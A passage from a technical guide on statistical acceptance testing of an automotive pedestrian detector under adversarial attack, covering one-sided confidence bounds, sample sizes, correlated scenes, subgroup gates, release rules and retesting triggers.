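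Wilson bound = [ p + z²/2n − z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The exact bound, also called Clopper-Pearson, is the true recall at which a detector would have a 5% chance of finding 460 or more of the 500. It has no such short formula.

| Method | Lower bound | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple normal | 90.004% | Yes |
| Wilson | 89.8% | No |
| Exact | 89.7% | No |

The simple bound is too generous here because it is based on the spread of results at the measured recall of 92%, and the spread is wider at a true recall of 90%. A detector with a true recall of exactly 90% would find at least 460 of 500 pedestrians in about 7.5% of tests, which is more than the 5% the plan allows. With either the Wilson or the exact bound, a detector needs at least 462 detections to pass.

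Most textbooks still present the simple interval, according to Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often its two-sided 95% version contains the true value. With 100 trials, it does so 95.2% of the time at a true rate of 10.6%, but 91.1% at 10.7%. Larger samples do not reliably help. At a true rate of 0.5%, the interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. These percentages stay the same if successes and failures are swapped, so a detector with 99.5% recall has this problem too.

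Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval among others, but they mainly studied two-sided intervals, and a verdict uses only the lower bound. Near 100% recall, the Wilson lower bound can be too high. It supports a 90% requirement after 25 detections in 25, although a detector with 90% recall would achieve that in 7% of tests. The exact method maintains at least its stated one-sided confidence level at every true recall. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) points out that it is usually stricter than necessary, but that is acceptable for a safety verdict on independent objects.

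The signed plan has to name the formula, because a supplier who sees 460 detections first can pick one that gives a pass. The plan also has to say that the bound is "one-sided", because the lower end of the simple two-sided 95% interval is 89.6%, which would fail.

### How many objects a test needs

When the detector misses nobody, the exact bound has a simple form. A detector with true recall R finds all n pedestrians with probability Rⁿ, so a test supports R at 95% confidence if

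Rⁿ ≤ 0.05

For R = 0.9, this takes 29 detections in 29. With 28 the probability is still 5.2%.

| Required recall | Objects needed with no miss | Objects needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 97% | 99 | 157 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Meeting the threshold suggested earlier, 99% of approaches confirmed in time, therefore takes at least 299 independent approaches without a failure. Ten successful drives out of ten support a rate of only 74%.

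These are the smallest tests that can be passed, and many good detectors fail them. A detector with a true recall of 95% finds 29 out of 29 pedestrians only 23% of the time. The team should instead estimate its detector's recall and choose a sample large enough to give a detector that good a fair chance of passing. A detector with a true recall of 95% must be tested on about 180 independent pedestrians to have an 80% chance of passing a 90% requirement. That number rises to about 1,300 if its true recall is 92%, and to about 5,400 if it is 91%. With the 500 pedestrians in the example, a detector with a true recall of 92% would pass only four times in ten.

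### Objects in the same scene

A test on 500 pedestrians is rarely 500 independent trials. Ten people at the same crossing share the same light, background and camera exposure, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the others. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the scenario as a common cause that affects sensor performance.

If each scene contains m objects and ρ is the correlation between the results for two objects in one scene, the effective number of objects is

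n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With 50 scenes of ten objects and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 objects carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. The Wilson bound for a measured recall of 92% drops from 89.8% to about 87%, and the detector would need to detect 472 of the 500 objects to pass.

Labelling more pedestrians in the same scenes barely increases the effective sample size. Labelling 20 in each of the 50 scenes raises it from 135 to 149, while labelling ten in each of 100 scenes raises it to 270. If a budget allows only 500 labelled pedestrians, labelling five in each of 100 scenes gives an effective sample size of 227.

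In practice nobody knows ρ beforehand, and scenes differ in size. The usual remedy is to resample whole scenes. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which measures how many planted errors automated reviewers find in scientific papers, uses this method with papers in place of scenes. Applied to the pedestrian test, it runs as follows:

1. Draw 50 scenes at random from the 50 tested, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
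2. Divide all detections in the drawn scenes by all pedestrians in them.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and sort the results.
4. Take the value below which 5% of the results lie as the lower bound.

The attack doesn't have to run again, because the software only recounts stored hits and misses.

Fifty scenes may be too few for this method. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of language models with 3 to 100 questions. Resampling gave intervals that were too narrow on small independent samples. When the questions came in groups and there were few data, the usual formula for grouped data also failed, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave the promised coverage. Resampling also breaks down if the detector misses nobody, because every draw then gives 100%. The team can instead count the scenes in which the detector finds everyone.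 If it does so in all 50, the exact method supports a claim that it finds everyone in at least 94% of such scenes.

Resampling scenes can't show how much a result depends on the particular patch that was printed. If all 500 pedestrians wear the same pattern, the test includes only one pattern, and another might hide twice as many people.

Whether a study counts frames or recorded sequences can change its outcome. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined lidar detectors that have to keep the share of wrong detections below a limit. They set a cut-off for rejecting uncertain detections under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it still met the limit under another, such as rain. When they treated frames as independent, they found that the cut-off broke some limits at long distance and in rain. But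 frames are dependent, which requires counting sequences instead. Neither KITTI nor nuScenes had enough sequences to show that any limit was met, and no change of condition showed that one was broken. Both datasets contain many thousands of frames, so a supplier's image count alone does not show how large the test was.

### Weak subgroups and many gates

An overall pass can hide a group of people whom the detector often misses. Suppose 40 of the 500 pedestrians are children and the detector finds 28 of them. Recall is 70% for children and 94% for adults, but the detector still finds 460 pedestrians overall, or 92%. The upper 95% bound for children is about 80%, so 40 children are enough to show that the detector fails the 90% requirement for them. In the SMIRK tests, an acceptable average similarly hid poor results for the construction worker.

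The plan has to name the groups in advance and include enough objects from each. Albertini and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which means dividing the population into groups and sampling from each. If children make up 5% of pedestrians, a proportional sample of 500 pedestrians includes only 25 children, too few to support 90% recall even if the system detects them all. The team should therefore include more children than their natural share and weight each group by its real share when calculating overall recall.

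Night and long distance need the same treatment if the claim covers them. Summary measures can hide the problem under such conditions. Patel and Jung found that in rain, the cut-off on the uncertainty score no longer met the limit, even though a standard measure of how well the score separates correct from wrong detections did not get worse. Cut-offs that did meet the limit after a change of condition rejected most of the correct detections. If developers find that a component meets its requirements in only part of its input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. A detector that passes by day and fails at night should therefore come with a stated restriction to daytime use.

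Searching for hard cases helps find such groups but gives a distorted estimate. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) selected frames with small, partly hidden or crowded pedestrians, and a detector missed 87.3% of the people in one selected set. That figure applies to frames chosen for their difficulty. If the team finds a weak group this way, it should add a gate for it and test that group on new data.

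Testing adults and children at two light levels and three distance bands creates 12 gates for each attack. If the detector must pass all of them, the team can keep the 5% error rate for each gate. A detector that is below the threshold in any one group has at most a 5% chance of passing overall, because it would have to pass that group's gate. However, adding gates makes a good detector more likely to fail at least one by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each gate and the results are independent, it passes all 12 only 28% of the time. With larger samples that raise the chance per gate to 99%, it passes all 12 89% of the time.

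Letting a supplier choose which gates to report creates the opposite risk. If the true recall is just below the threshold in all 12 groups, the chance that at least one gate passes is up to 46%. The report therefore has to list every gate in the plan.

### Fail and inconclusive

In the example of 460 detections, the Wilson lower bound is 89.8% and the corresponding upper bound is 93.8%. The test hasn't shown that recall is at least 90%, but it hasn't shown that recall is lower either. Patel and Jung use three outcomes for this reason, and a verdict on recall can do the same:

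- **Pass:** the lower bound is at or above the threshold.
- **Fail:** the upper bound is below the threshold.
- **Inconclusive:** the threshold lies between the bounds.

The build cannot go into cars if it fails the test or the result is inconclusive. A fail requires a better detector or a narrower function, while an inconclusive result may require only more test data.

Adding data after a failed test gives a detector another chance to pass by luck. If the team tests 500 pedestrians, the detector doesn't pass, and the team adds another 500 and applies the same 95% bound to all 1,000, a detector at the threshold has about an 8% chance of passing at one of the two attempts. Further rounds raise that chance. A simple correction is to plan both rounds beforehand and use a 97.5% bound at each, which keeps the total chance at or below 5%.

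### A complete verdict table

The following invented results are for pedestrians 20 to 30 metres away, just beyond the stopping distance at 50 km/h. The test set has 3,000 pedestrians in 600 scenes of five. The within-scene correlation is 0.3, which reduces the effective sample size to 1,364. The bounds are one-sided 95% Wilson bounds for that sample size. Readers can check them by hand, and the exact method gives the same verdicts. A real report would resample by scene.

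| Gate | Budget | Threshold | Result | Lower and upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | None | 97% | 2,946 found (98.2%) | 97.5% and 98.7% | Pass |
| Black-box: three surrogates, 10,000 queries per pedestrian | L∞, 8/255 | 90% | 2,790 found (93.0%) | 91.8% and 94.1% | Pass |
| Grey-box: architecture, training data and preprocessing known, weights unknown | L∞, 8/255 | 90% | 2,730 found (91.0%) | 89.6% and 92.2% | Inconclusive |
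| White-box: weights and defences known | L∞, 8/255 | 90% | 2,130 found (71.0%) | 68.9% and 73.0% | Fail |

The grey-box result is above 90%, but its lower bound is not. If the team had wrongly treated all 3,000 pedestrians as independent, the bound would have been 90.1% and the detector would have passed the gate. If the true recall is 91%, the team would need about 12,000 pedestrians in 2,400 scenes to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 90%. Improving the detector may cost less than testing at that scale.

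The white-box failure leaves no such doubt. More pedestrians would narrow the interval around 71% without bringing it near the threshold.

A complete report repeats the table for every distance band and named group, with the false-alarm and run-time gates beside it.

### Deciding on mixed results

Deciding from the table whether the build may be released requires a rule. Hellstern, Langhanki and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Security Approval Criteria*, find no uniform criteria for this decision at product level, so two assessors could reach different verdicts from the same table unless the plan sets the rule.

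The strictest rule is that every gate must pass. It is easy to check, and the example build fails under it. Suppliers may respond by leaving hard tests out of their plans, since one failure would block a release. The assessor can counter this by checking the gates against the risk assessment before testing starts.

A second rule weights the gates by the feasibility of the attack. Suppose the team rates the black-box attack high, the grey-box attack medium and the white-box attack low, then takes a weighted average of the three recalls. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 give 88.7%, which is below the threshold, while weights of 10, 3 and 1 give 91.0%, which is above it. The measurements give no reason to prefer either set of weights. If someone later publishes a way to extract the model and the white-box rating rises to high, the second average drops to 83%, when the build may already be in thousands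 of cars.

Averaging also lets strong recall under black-box attack offset weak recall under white-box attack, even though a white-box attacker could still hide a pedestrian. Using the rating to decide which gates the system must pass without exception is more defensible.

The third rule is conditional release, where the build goes out despite a failed gate because another measure reduces the risk and a named person accepts the remainder. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for protocols that define who is responsible for escalation, remediation and risk decisions. For the pedestrian detector, the record would need at least these entries:

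- the failed gate and its result
- the compensating measure, with its own test against the same attacker
- the roads, speeds and software version to which the release applies
- the risk owner, who has the authority to withdraw the release
- an expiry date, and the events that end the release earlier

The second entry is the most likely to lack substance. A lower speed limit gives the detector more frames, but it doesn't help if the attack hides the same person in every frame. Encrypting the weights doesn't count as compensation if the low feasibility rating already assumes they stay secret. An independent radar that triggers the brakes could work if it passes its own test.

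The best combination follows the split suggested for thresholds. The build must pass on clean images and under every attack rated high or medium, and only the remaining gates can qualify for conditional release. The example build still cannot be released, because the grey-box attack is rated medium and its gate is inconclusive. If new data changed that result to a pass, the risk owner could then decide about the white-box failure. Recall under that attack is 71% against a threshold of 90%, so the compensating measure would have to provide much of the protection.

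### Passes that are worth nothing

A correct calculation can still rest on an invalid test. Four faults are enough to void a pass.

| Fault | Effect | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| The team moved the threshold after seeing the results | At 89% instead of 90%, the grey-box gate in the example passes | Date and signature of the plan against the log of the first attack |
| The team tuned the attack too little | Measured recall is too high, however many pedestrians the test includes | Convergence curve and sanity checks, with a rerun on a small sample |
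| The team reused the test data | The build may pass because developers chose it for its score on those images | Log of every run on the test set, including failed builds |
| The supplier shipped a different version | Nobody has measured the recall of the software in the car | Checksums read from a production vehicle |

A team that switches to another interval formula, counts pedestrians instead of scenes or drops a difficult distance band changes the requirement just as effectively as if it had moved the threshold, even though the 90% in the report stays the same.

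To check the attack's tuning, the assessor can choose 100 pedestrians at random and repeat the attack with twice the steps and new random starts. If the attack hides eight people who had previously counted as detected, the original recall was about eight percentage points too high on that sample, and the assessor has to rerun the whole test with the stronger settings.

Reused data can produce a pass by luck. A detector with a true recall of exactly 90% finds at least 462 of 500 independent pedestrians in about 4% of tests. If a supplier tests ten such builds and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. Builds tested on the same images tend to share their errors, which lowers that chance. But developers who study the misses and retrain to fix them are fitting the detector to those images. The team should keep the final test set away from developers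 and replace it once its results have influenced a design decision.

Cars often ship with a different version of the network from the one tested, without anyone intending to deceive. For example, the security team might test a build in March, and another team might compress the network in April to fit the control unit. The car then ships with the March report, which covers only the uncompressed network.

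### When to test again

Owotogbe and colleagues write that earlier evidence can become outdated when the data a system encounters, the deployed model or the deployment conditions change. Evidence from a security test can also become outdated when the car stays the same, because attackers learn new methods.

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | An attack may find weaknesses that the old model lacked | All digital gates, with newly generated attacks, and the strongest physical patterns |
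| Compression, for example to 8-bit arithmetic | Recall may fall, or the attack may lose its gradient and look weaker | Clean gate and all attacks, scored on the compressed build |
| New camera or lens | Sharpness, colours and viewing angle change | Clean and digital gates on new recordings, and physical tests |
| Newly published attack | The old test may have missed a stronger search | The new attack on the unchanged build |
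| Published way to extract the weights | The feasibility rating rises | The rating and the release decision, without new measurements if the white-box results are still valid |
| New roads or weather in the operational design domain | The test data do not represent them | All gates on data from the new conditions |

When a model has been compressed, the team can sometimes shorten retesting by showing that the original and compressed builds give identical outputs on clean and attacked images. Similar average recall isn't enough, since each build may miss different people. The comparison should also include images altered to attack the compressed build.

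When a new attack is published, the team needs to try it quickly on a few hundred pedestrians. If recall falls well below the lowest value from earlier attacks, the team can reopen the release decision without waiting for the full test. If the attack does little damage, the team has to check that it adapted the attack correctly to its detector before relying on the result.

Development teams change software far more often than they can repeat a full test, so a short automated test for every build is worthwhile. Negura and Grobler (2022) recommend building robustness tests into the development pipeline, with pass/fail criteria based on a single metric, in *Automating Adversarial Robustness Testing of DNN Models*, a set of slides promoting the mapping company NavInfo's testing platform. They also warn that no one attack suits every scenario and that testers have to cover all the attacks relevant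 to a weakness. A quick run that produces a single number cannot cover all of those attacks.

Such a test might use 300 pedestrians, each from a different scene, and run the model on clean images and on images attacked with FGSM and 20 steps of PGD. PGD takes 6,000 gradient calculations, or five minutes at 20 a second. The software compares each build with the last fully tested one on the same pedestrians. If 20 are newly missed and five newly found, recall has fallen by five percentage points with a standard error of 1.6, which is clear enough to stop the build. If eight are newly missed and five newly found, the drop of one point is smaller than its standard error of 1.2, so it could be due to chance.

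The short test, like a low-budget attack in the budget sweep, can reject a build but can't renew a pass. It can catch a broken preprocessing step or a defence that someone switched off by mistake. But twenty steps may be too few for the new weights, and developers gradually become familiar with the fixed set of 300 pedestrians. A run on stored images also leaves out the printed patches, the new camera and any attack designed for a defence that the team has just changed. The pipeline should therefore label a successful run "no regression found" and reserve "pass" for the full test.
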